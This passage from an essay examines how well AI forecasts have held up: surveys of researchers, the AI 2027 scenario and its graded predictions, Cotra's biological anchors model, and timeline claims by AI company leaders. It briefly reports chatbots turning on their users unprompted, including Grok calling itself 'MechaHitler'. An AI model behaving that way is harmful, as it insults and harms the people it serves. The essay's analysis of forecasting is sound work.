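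This is a good defence of the questions about risk, where different wordings produced similar medians of 5 or 10 per cent, but it works less well for the dates. Researchers give 2047 or 2116 depending on whether the question mentions tasks or occupations, so it is hard to say what their opinion is, let alone whether it is accurate. Readers also treat the dates as forecasts. VentureBeat reported the median as a plain probability in the headline *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, and the 2017 paper's abstract had already told policymakers that "researchers predict" AI will outperform people at various jobs by particular years.

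The surveys are much larger than RAND's 1964 Delphi study and report probabilities more clearly, but they too publish the views of a group in which no individual has a record to defend. Some of the 2016 respondents gave the probability that each milestone would be feasible by 2026, and those forecasts can now be checked. Given their answers and agreement on which milestones had become feasible, AI Impacts could still calculate a Brier score for the group. It could also test whether asking for years or asking for probabilities produces better forecasts, instead of continuing to average the two.

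## Scenarios and timeline models

Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys give a year for human-level machines but don't describe the events leading up to it. A scenario describes those events, so readers can start checking it long before the final date. Kahn and Wiener gave up much of this advantage by disclaiming prediction and offering eight variations on their Standard World. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives dates and figures throughout its story and states that "our goal is predictive accuracy".

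### How the authors built *AI 2027*

The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from 2025 onwards. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. Its systems take over programming in early 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year, meaning they are much better than the best people at virtually all intellectual work.

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked at OpenAI until 2024. He and four co-authors, among them Eli Lifland and Scott Alexander, first wrote the scenario up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started over. Afterwards they added a second, more hopeful ending in which development slows down.

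Choosing the most likely next step each time doesn't always produce the most likely story. Suppose a writer gives event A a 60 per cent chance and event B a 40 per cent chance. Three equally likely events could follow A, so each story that starts with A has a 20 per cent chance. Only one event could follow B, so that story has a 40 per cent chance. A writer who always takes the more likely step will choose A and end up with a story half as likely as the one that starts with B. Even if each of ten steps has an 80 per cent chance given the steps before it, the whole story has only about an 11 per cent chance, so it makes more sense to grade the claims one at a time than to grade the story as a whole.

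### The pace of progress

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the part of the scenario set in 2025. For each numerical prediction, they estimated a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reach $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, so its valuation grew at 2/6, or about 0.33, of the scenario's pace.

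For a benchmark, it is simpler to compare the predicted and actual gains by a given date. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, was 72 per cent at the start. The authors predicted 85 per cent by mid-2025, a gain of 13 points, but the best system reached 74.5 per cent, a gain of 2.5 points, or 19 per cent of the predicted gain. Respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025 also overestimated progress on this benchmark.

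Across all the numerical predictions, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at about 65 per cent. According to the notes to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, so they averaged within each category before combining the categories. Giving all fifteen equal weight would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Their choice is defensible, because computing power was mostly on schedule and the main uncertainty is about what companies can do with it, but the difference between these results shows that the data only loosely determine the pace.

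The authors expected OpenAI's annualised revenue to reach $18 billion, which was close to the actual figure of about $20 billion. The forecasts from AI Digest's respondents were far too low.

The grade for the forecast of METR's time horizons depends on which curve is used. The published graph of expected growth contained an error and did not match the central curve from the April 2025 model that it was meant to illustrate. Progress ran at 0.66 of the pace on the published curve, which makes the forecast much too fast, but at 1.04 of the pace on the intended curve, which makes it almost exactly right. For accountability, the published curve should count, because it was the one readers saw and could have acted on. The intended curve is a better test of whether the underlying reasoning worked.

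The speed-up that AI gives to software research was even harder to grade, because nobody measures it directly. The authors had estimated it for early 2025, but they lowered their estimate after METR published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old one for the beginning, so the speed-up came out far behind schedule, even though they believed it had grown during the year. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, has said that this grade is arguably too harsh.

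Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the story's descriptive claims to be on schedule, though they acknowledged that one passage on how companies train models had already been true when they published it. They had given OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but the real leaders were at most about two months apart. They had also written that 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, in which chatbots had turned on their users unprompted. When xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", they called this a potential counterexample but did not reach a verdict, because users had partly provoked it.

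At least one outsider graded the scenario more leniently than its own forecasters did, even though forecasters who grade themselves have an obvious motive to be lenient. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in the autumn of 2025, put reality about one month behind the story. The forecasters' own estimate, 65 per cent of the predicted pace, implies a lag of about two months by then.

### A grade that keeps moving

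Lifland and Kokotajlo used the multiplier to revise the dates of later events in the scenario. In *AI 2027*, the advance from automated programming to superintelligence takes all of 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, 21 months become 32, so the advance would run from around the end of 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they expected it to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

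This is a sensible way to learn from a forecast, but it can also protect the forecast from being proved wrong. Forecasters can account for almost any delay by lowering the multiplier and choosing a later date, much as Hines could keep his forecasts "on track" by giving them more time. The authors say that one should also check whether events are heading in a different direction altogether, but they don't say how slow progress would have to be before they abandoned the scenario.

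The estimate rose from 65 to about 75 per cent in July 2026. A month later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By then they had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, which had missed badly. Old predictions are of little use for measuring the current pace, but readers who compare these figures should know that the set of predictions behind them changed.

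In the same update, the authors said their worst numerical error was their forecast for a survey measure of how prominent AI is in the public mind. The measure had hardly moved, but AI seemed much more prominent to them, so they wondered whether they should have picked a better one. They may be right, but people write resolution criteria in advance so that a forecaster can't change the measure after a miss. The authors also conceded that China had not merged its AI projects by mid-2026, although it does in their story.

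The largest revision came in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which put actual progress five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*.

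Less than three months earlier, their own model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92. The model was supposed to improve on the one behind *AI 2027*. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the team had moved the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because they had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point. On the speed-up, *AI 2027* now looks closer than the more careful work that replaced it.

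However, METR's figure is an estimate for one company, with a wide range. In August the research speed-up was still far behind schedule. It may have surged in the autumn, but if it can go from far behind schedule to five months ahead in one season, probably nobody can measure it well.

All of the team now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance below 50 per cent and complains that many people who revised their forecasts after METR's report should have done so months earlier.

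Since August the team's forecasts have applied only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and in November the team called for a pause. If a pause happens, nobody will be able to score their dates. The milestones are also hard to resolve. An "automated coder" exists once the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, but outsiders can't observe that preference if the company never has to choose.

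### The likeliest year and the median year

Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a forecast that AGI would arrive in 2027. The authors added a note to the website in November 2025 to correct this. When they published, 2027 was their modal (single most likely) year, but their medians were later.

The modal and median years of a forecast can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 20 per cent in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029, and smaller chances in each later year. Her modal year is 2027, but she gives only a 25 per cent chance that AGI will have arrived by the end of it. Her median is the end of 2029, when the running total reaches 50 per cent. The median is later than the mode because AGI can't arrive much sooner than 2027 but could arrive much later.

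Lifland had three dates for a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading company can do, but faster and more cheaply. In the story it arrives in March 2027. The model he helped build gave a median of December 2028. His own median, after allowing for things the model might have missed, was 2030. If a critic held him to one of these dates, he could point to another.

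The authors disclosed the difference. *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander's announcement of the project, explained that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 while they were writing, and suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would move this fast or faster about one time in five. But many more people see the title than read the explanation. If 2027 passes without AGI, critics will say that the forecast failed, the authors will say that their medians were later, and both will have a point.

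The team now publishes full probability distributions, which allow a better test of its forecasts. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave the automated coder a 10 per cent chance of arriving by January 2027, 50 per cent by November 2027 and 90 per cent by April 2030. Lifland's dates for the same probabilities were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. Once an automated coder exists, anybody can compare the accuracy of the two forecasts using the continuous ranked probability score.

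They also revise often. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Four months later he moved it to November 2027. People should revise their forecasts as evidence comes in, but someone who has published many dates can always point to the most accurate one afterwards. A fair scorer would have to include every version, weighted by how long it stood.

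### Checking a model before its date

When forecasters publish the calculation behind a predicted date, other people can look for mistakes before that date arrives. The *AI 2027* team offered to pay for criticism of their timelines model. In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of it.

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and Kokotajlo reject most of the criticisms but accept that titotal found a bug in the code. Fixing it made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. They paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Together, all the corrections and improvements moved the main method's median, using Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30 per cent.

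Titotal had also backcast the model, running it backwards to see whether it reproduced what had already happened. It fitted the past badly, largely because of the bug. The authors had not backcast the model before publishing. After the repair, one version fitted past time horizons much better and another fitted them worse, and the authors admit that the better fit was luck.

Even a good fit would not have proved much. As titotal showed and the authors agree, many curves can fit the same few years of data and then diverge widely. Backcasting can expose a bad model, but it can't identify the right one among several that fit.

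Titotal's deeper objection is that nobody should make important decisions using a model that has neither strong theory nor much evidence behind it. Lifland answers that people can't avoid assuming something about AI's future. Someone deciding whether to go to law school would pay a lot now for a career that AGI might cut short, and ignoring the question amounts to assuming that AGI is far away. This resembles Helmer's argument that planners need forecasts whether or not the forecasts are good. The weakness of both arguments is that they give people a reason to make their best guess, but not to trust a particular model's forecast. Titotal's advice to choose plans that would work under very different timelines doesn't depend on any model being right, and Lifland largely accepts it.

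Readers can also change a model's inputs and see how the date changes. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a model simple enough to work by hand. It starts with how many times faster programmers work with AI, subtracts 1 to get the part due to AI, and assumes that this part doubles at regular intervals until programmers are 20 times faster. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2 and a doubling time of five months. The part due to AI must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, these take about 21 months, from August 2026 to May 2028.

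| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 1.2 times | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 4 times | 5 months | September 2027 |

The speed-up of 1.2 is the upper end of the range in a METR study, although METR thought its figures were too low. The speed-up of 4 is the average that Anthropic's staff reported in an internal survey, and the doubling time of 3.5 months also comes from Anthropic's surveys. The available evidence on these two inputs alone is therefore consistent with dates about 20 months apart, even if growth stays regular.

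The team were encouraged that this approach, time horizons and company revenue all led to similar dates. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though they concede they may have favoured their existing views without noticing. Lifland had also seen the simple model's output before he settled his inputs for it. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if three separate teams had produced the dates.

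### The biological anchors model

The best-known earlier timeline model is old enough for people to see which of its inputs were wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, using the human brain and biological evolution as reference points, or "anchors". She then projected when someone could afford that much computation, given falling computing prices, rising budgets and more efficient algorithms. Her median estimate was around 2050.

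A reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Alexander's retrospective on Cotra's model. He finds that Cotra was close on computing prices and corporate spending, so she more or less foresaw the huge investment in data centres. But she assumed that algorithms would become 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 1.3⁵, or about 3.7, and the second by 3⁵, or 243. Even with everything else correct, the model would have underestimated effective computing power by a factor of about 65.

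Cotra had relied mainly on one study of progress on an old image-recognition task. Later research found that progress looks about ten times faster or slower depending on the task, and that it is slow on easy tasks where researchers have already found most of the improvements. Cotra had said at the time that the rate of progress was the input she was least sure of.

The blogger nostalgebraist identified part of the problem well before the outcome was known, arguing that the model's elaborate structure concealed its dependence on one or two uncertain numbers. Nostalgebraist focused on the estimate for the price of computing, which turned out fine, and mentioned algorithms only as a secondary example. An early audit can thus find that a model is fragile without identifying which estimate will be wrong.

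A less charitable explanation is that a modeller with many uncertain inputs can adjust them until the date looks respectable, and a date in the 2030s would not have looked respectable in 2020. This is very hard to rule out for any model of this kind. Still, Cotra had little published evidence on algorithms to choose from. She also published each input separately, so critics could trace the failure to one of them, which they could not do with a survey that gives only a date.

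Cotra now also makes forecasts that she can check within a year. In January 2026 she published a set for that year on her blog, and she revisited ten of them five months early in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Her forecast for time horizons already looked too low by March, so she was still erring in the same direction as in 2020.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario that described each year up to 2026. He published it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Collier (2026) went through it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* and called the predictions "frighteningly accurate".

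He had expected companies to turn text predictors into chatbots, then train them to write notes to themselves while working on a problem. Companies would then combine them into what he called bureaucracies, in which one AI system hands work to another and a third reviews it. All of this happened roughly when he said it would. He also correctly expected AI revenue in 2023 to cover training costs of more than $100 million. He predicted American restrictions on selling chips to China, but expected them in 2024, two years later than they came.

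Some of his predictions came true, but not for the reasons he gave. He thought companies would produce capable agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. They used mathematics, programming and web research instead. A grader would count his prediction of capable agents in 2025 as correct only by looking at the result and ignoring his explanation.

His political predictions did much worse. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate systems for different ideological groups. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this". Later in the conversation he wondered whether the propaganda might be as effective as he had predicted without anybody noticing, since the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. That could be true, but if effective propaganda can go unnoticed, no ordinary check could count against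 this part of the forecast.

Nardo also finds, claim by claim, that the technical forecasts held up and most of the political and cultural ones did not. (Nardo also points readers to an independent evaluation on LessWrong.) *AI 2027* fits this pattern too, since its revenue figure was good and its chapter on China was mistaken. However, Kokotajlo also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, and it got worse because new factories took longer to build than he thought. So the divide may be between forecasts about software and forecasts about everything else. That would match the audits of postwar forecasts, in which predictions about computing were more accurate than those about almost any other subject.

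Kokotajlo, like Kahn and Wiener, denies that he was confident of every detail. When he introduced *AI 2027*, he hoped only that the story would "rhyme with reality", which is a much looser standard than predictive accuracy. But he commits to one course of events for each year, and he has reviewed both stories and identified his mistakes. Other people graded Kahn and Wiener's list of innovations, but only decades later.

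The grades so far cover the less important claims in *AI 2027*. Its main claims are that AI will automate its own development, that this will lead rapidly to superintelligence, and that the outcome will depend on whether the systems share human aims. A reader of the February grading pointed out that nobody can grade the claim that a model is "aligned" until something goes wrong. *Situational Awareness* (2026), an outsider's two-year scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, has the same gap, listing AGI by 2027 as open and superintelligence as pending. A good record on revenue and chatbots is some evidence that a forecaster understands the field, but it is little help in judging what happens once AI does the research.

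The success of "What 2026 Looks Like" is also somewhat weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it seems. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote it, and *AI 2027* lists earlier forecasting successes among its sources, but people reread the essay in 2026 because so much of it had come true. If a hundred people had written such stories in 2021, readers would remember the best one, and its author would look skilled even if much of its accuracy came from luck. *AI 2027* is a better test in this respect because it was famous before anyone knew how it would turn out.

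## What AI company leaders predicted and what happened

The heads of AI companies reach far more people than any forecasting panel. They make most of their predictions in talks, interviews and posts, usually without a probability and almost never with criteria for judging whether they came true. The examples below come from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of Tesla and xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and from documents by Anthropic and OpenAI. Most are famous, and predictions often become famous because they were bold or wrong, so these examples are not a fair sample for calculating a success rate.

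### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025 Amodei said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, according to the transcript of the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how it should fit with other code.

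His outer deadline for the 90 per cent was therefore September 2025. He didn't say whose code he meant, and whether he was right depends heavily on that. That autumn, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction as a claim about all code. Claude gave it an F, estimating that AI wrote about 40 per cent of all code but only 20 to 25 per cent of the code that made it into finished products.

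A more charitable reading is that Amodei meant code at Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, an October 2025 analysis by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic's staff merged, or added to the company's shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached about 90 per cent. The company-wide share may have been close to 90 per cent if scripts that people run once and throw away are included.

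| Whose code counts | Share written by AI in autumn 2025 | Was the prediction right? |
|---|---|---|
| Finished products everywhere | 20–25% | No |
| All code everywhere | About 40% | No |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% | No |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Closer to 90% than 50% | Perhaps |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% | Yes |

The prediction's deadline matters almost as much as its scope. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said AI had written all of his code for over two months. Cherny is not a typical programmer, but the company average was rising too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of merged code at more than 80 per cent in May 2026, fourteen months after the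 prediction. The share was presumably still below 90 per cent, since Anthropic would otherwise have reported the higher figure.

The same document puts the share in the low single digits before February 2025, which makes the miss look more respectable. Amodei predicted a rise from perhaps 3 per cent to 90, and by October the share had reached about 50, a little over half the predicted increase. A forecast of "no change" would have been wrong by about 47 percentage points, compared with about 40 for his. By May 2026 "no change" would have been wrong by at least 77 points, while his forecast of "essentially all" was off by less than 20. He correctly predicted a very large rise that many people doubted, but he expected it too early.

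Redwood Research's post takes "three to six months" to mean roughly a 65 per cent chance of success within six months. A miss at that probability has a Brier score of 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 for a coin flip but well below the maximum of 1.

### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic (2025) also put a forecast in writing, in a filing to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy dated 6 March 2025. It defined "powerful AI" as a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, could use every interface available to a person doing digital work, would reason through tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks, and could control laboratory equipment and robots.

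This definition is much better than those in most predictions of AGI. The problem is the date, which Anthropic and Amodei gave in several forms.

| Where | Wording | When it would have failed |
|---|---|---|
| The filing | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Hard to say it ever would |
| The filing, another passage | "will be built during this Administration" | January 2029 |
| Anthropic's web summary | "we expect" it in "late 2026 or early 2027" | Around spring 2027 |
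| Amodei's talk that month | Two, three or "maybe four" years, with "70 or 80 percent" confidence | March 2029 |

Anthropic's web summary presents a possible early date as an expected one. In the summer of 2027, a critic will quote the summary and a defender will quote the filing. Only Amodei's spoken version could be scored properly. At 75 per cent, its Brier score would be 0.06 if such systems exist by March 2029 and 0.56 if they don't.

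As of early December 2026, the period named in the summary has barely begun. AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so it seems close to the Nobel standard in mathematics, or already past it. The definition also requires AI to meet that standard in most other disciplines and to control physical equipment.

At Davos in January 2026, the journalist Zanny Minton Beddoes asked Amodei whether he still stood by 2026 or 2027. "I don't think that's going to turn out to be that far off," he replied, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He appeared to keep the date but then moved it a little, saying that it could easily take a few years but that he found it very hard to see how it could take longer than that.

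In the same answer, Amodei made a new prediction that "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model that does "most, maybe all" of a software engineer's work from end to end. Within days, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* that Amodei had said AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year, leaving out "might" and "most, maybe". If engineers still have jobs to do in January 2027, many readers will remember a failed prediction that Amodei did not quite make, although he has given enough interviews to know that journalists will report his predictions this way.

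### Agents at work and the research intern

Altman's best-known forecast is also more cautious than people remember. In January 2025 he wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and that they might "materially change the output of companies", according to VentureBeat (2025). An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks instead of only answering questions.

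A year later, Newport judged in *Why Didn't AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that it had not happened. Agents had become good at programming, but there was nothing comparable for other work. In one of his examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes failing to choose an item from a drop-down menu on a property website.

Read literally, the forecast could hardly turn out wrong. "May" allows for any outcome, and a single useful programming agent could count as the first to join the workforce. The second half, about the output of companies, sets a higher standard, and Newport seems right that agents did not meet it in 2025. At some companies, they may just have been late. OpenAI has since published figures for its own research staff, in which agents worked fewer total hours than people until June 2026 but 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Hours of running software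 are not the same as output, and few companies resemble OpenAI, but the change came about a year and a half after Altman's post.

Those figures appeared in a report on a different target. In October 2025 Altman said OpenAI was on track for an "intern-level research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). On 6 September 2026 the company announced it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

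OpenAI set a date for this prediction and says it came true on time. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured the results and judged whether it had succeeded. Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI had succeeded by its "own metrics".

Much of the evidence concerns how heavily researchers use agents. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. That shows that staff find agents useful, or at least that nobody is rationing them, but not how well the agents work. OpenAI also had an AI system classify whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding cases with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours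 had needed at least one human intervention, and the definition of an intern also covers tasks that take several days.

The definition allows for human direction, so the claim may well be fair. OpenAI published the intervention rate and warned that its measurements were preliminary, so a sceptic can see where the claim is weak. The next goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is a harder test. OpenAI could make a claim of success much more convincing by naming the tasks and an outside judge now.

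Companies have also made forecasts that were too cautious. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of forecasts, records that OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, so the forecast was about two years too slow, at least in that field.

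Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, came closer. The same collection quotes him as saying in 2025 that AI-based "world-class mathematicians" were likely to emerge within a year. Todd lists him among the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics, and notes that the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

### Musk's moving date and Hassabis's steadier one

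Musk has given more dates than any other leader. The earliest below comes from a *New York Times* interview quoted in the online ledger AGIRecord, and the 2022 date comes from Fortune (2022). *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) is the source for the April 2024 prediction. The January 2026 prediction comes from the World Economic Forum's transcript of his appearance at Davos.

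| When he said it | What he said | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years" | 2025 |
| May 2022 | AGI most likely by 2029 | 2029 |
| April 2024 | AI "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 |
| 2025 | Digital superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human this year, "no later than next year" | End of 2027 |
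| August 2026 | AI superhuman at "anything digital" by the end of next year | End of 2027 |
| September 2026 | AI could outperform people in all fields | End of 2027 or 2028 |

Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares Musk's April 2024 and August 2026 statements and concludes that he "quietly" pushed the date back from 2025 to 2027. Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles, describes a pattern in which Musk makes a bold prediction, misses it and sets a new date. Gizmodo (2025) found the same pattern at the end of 2025. Musk answered "Next year" when a Google employee asked in May 2024 how long it would be until AGI, and by December 2025 he was saying that xAI might get there in 2026.

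The charge is fair for 2024 to 2026, and "next year for sure" is the worst of the statements because it leaves no room for doubt. The full list weakens the charge a little. Musk gave the date that looked most cautious, 2029, in 2022, then brought it forward by four years before it began to slip. Between 2020 and August 2026 his outer date moved only from 2025 to 2027, while someone who always said "five years" would have moved it by six years. The wording also changes from row to row, and a machine that can do anything digital is not the same as one that is vastly smarter than people. Mehta (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, reports the September version, which covers all fields and allows an extra year.

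Musk has given seven dates and may also decide for himself when the prediction has come true, which leaves little for anyone else to judge. On 22 November 2026 he wrote that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to a news item that srmanuel (2026) reposted on an internet forum under the title *Welcome to the Singularity*. Even the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts are among the most aggressive, still expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027.

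Hassabis has changed his view less. At Davos in January 2026, Minton Beddoes reminded him that he had given a 50 per cent chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline". His standard is stricter than most. Kahn quotes him as including the "highest levels of human creativity", such as inventing an important conjecture, not only proving one.

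Even his predictions are not entirely consistent. Kahn also reports a range of "five to 10 years", or 2031 to 2036, but even odds of success by the end of the decade would put about half the probability before that range starts. In 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, he thought that systems able to invent their own scientific hypotheses were probably three to five years away. None of these predictions can be scored before 2028, so his reputation for caution rests so far on the dates he chose, not on results.

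### Six months that took six to eighteen

Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and judged that people would have "done pretty well" by assuming that what AI company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

The prediction about code fits his rule. Amodei allowed six months at most, and after fourteen months AI was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged at Anthropic. The first large effects of agents at OpenAI also fit, if Altman's prediction is read generously.

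The rule is less clear for longer forecasts. Six months becoming 18 could mean a delay of up to a year, or that things take up to three times as long. Anthropic's two-year forecast of powerful AI would come true by early 2028 on the first reading and by about 2031 on the second. Musk's April 2024 prediction had 21 months to run. Tripling that to 63 months gives the middle of 2029, which matches the date he gave in 2022.

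A one-year delay may hardly matter to a business choosing software, but it matters much more to a government writing a law or a student choosing a degree. Correcting leaders' predictions by routinely adding a year also works only if the leaders don't know about it. Otherwise, a company that wants attention has a reason to name an earlier date.

### Reasons to predict an early date

AI companies need enormous sums of money before they earn it back, and investors will pay more for a share of something two years away than twenty. Marcus argues that Musk's errors are always in the direction that raises his share price, and that he has no reason to stop while journalists repeat his predictions without mentioning his earlier ones. Electrek ties Musk's AGI claims to Tesla's second year of falling sales and collapse in earnings. Recruitment gives companies a similar motive, since talented researchers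 want to be where the important work is about to happen.

Predicting early dates also helps companies lobby governments. In its filing, Anthropic used its forecast to argue for prompt action, including tighter controls on chip exports to China, 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and AI in every federal task that involves processing text, images, audio or video. Anthropic could profit from all of these. But it also made requests that a company concerned only with sales would have had little reason to make. It asked the government to build up its ability to test powerful models for national security risks, and said that developers like itself should have to run such tests if the evidence showed critical dangers.

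Defenders of the leaders usually reply that these people see models months before the public does and mean what they say. There is some truth in this. Amodei was describing his own staff when he said at Davos that some of his engineers no longer wrote code. In the council talk, he accepted that people might laugh at him for ten years if progress stopped. Leaders also don't always raise expectations. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025, amid rumours that OpenAI had already achieved AGI, Altman asked excited fans to expect less.

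Even honest heads of AI companies would tend to predict early dates because, like AGI researchers, they are partly self-selected optimists. Their access to unreleased models should help most with forecasts a few months ahead. Yet Amodei's 90 per cent prediction, which on the charitable reading was about the near future of his own company, was still far too early.

Financial incentives can't fully explain the dates. Hassabis has consistently given later dates than Amodei or Musk, even though he works for Alphabet, a listed company that competes for the same customers and researchers.

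### Revisiting a miss

Unlike Kokotajlo, Cotra and Todd, none of the four leaders appears to have published an account of his failed predictions. Amodei defended the 90 per cent claim twice in the autumn of 2025. In September he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people thought the prediction had failed because the company hadn't fired 90 per cent of its engineers. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of its customers. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90 per cent of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

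Redwood Research's post treats this as a bigger fault than the original error. Journalists reported the first half of the answer, and Amodei did not clearly correct them. Anthropic also wants governments to trust its warnings about dangerous AI, and a loose claim about something as easy to count as lines of code can damage that trust as well as Amodei's reputation. The post recommends that the company publish such figures in formal documents and describe how staff measured them. *When AI builds itself* later gave a company-wide figure for merged code, which is close to what the post recommended.

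Altman has publicly revised a view toward expecting faster progress. Marcus quotes him as saying in September 2026 that a year earlier he had not thought OpenAI was on a short path to superintelligence, but that he now thinks it may happen. The closest thing to an admission of error about agents came from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that the industry had been making "overpredictions" and that this would be the decade of the agent, not the year.

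A bet would hold Musk more directly accountable for his predictions. Marcus says he twice offered him one, for a million dollars, and never received an answer. *How Elon Musk’s Promises for Self-Driving, AI and Robots Clashed With Reality* (Wayt, 2025) lists robot manufacturing, robotaxis and AI models among the promises for 2025 that fell short. Musk kept giving dates for all three.

Challenging only people who make specific predictions could discourage them from doing so. Amodei drew months of criticism because he named a percentage and a deadline, while executives who spoke vaguely of a coming transformation drew none. Redwood Research acknowledges that its post might discourage clear predictions, and promises to praise company heads who make them.

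### What the law punishes

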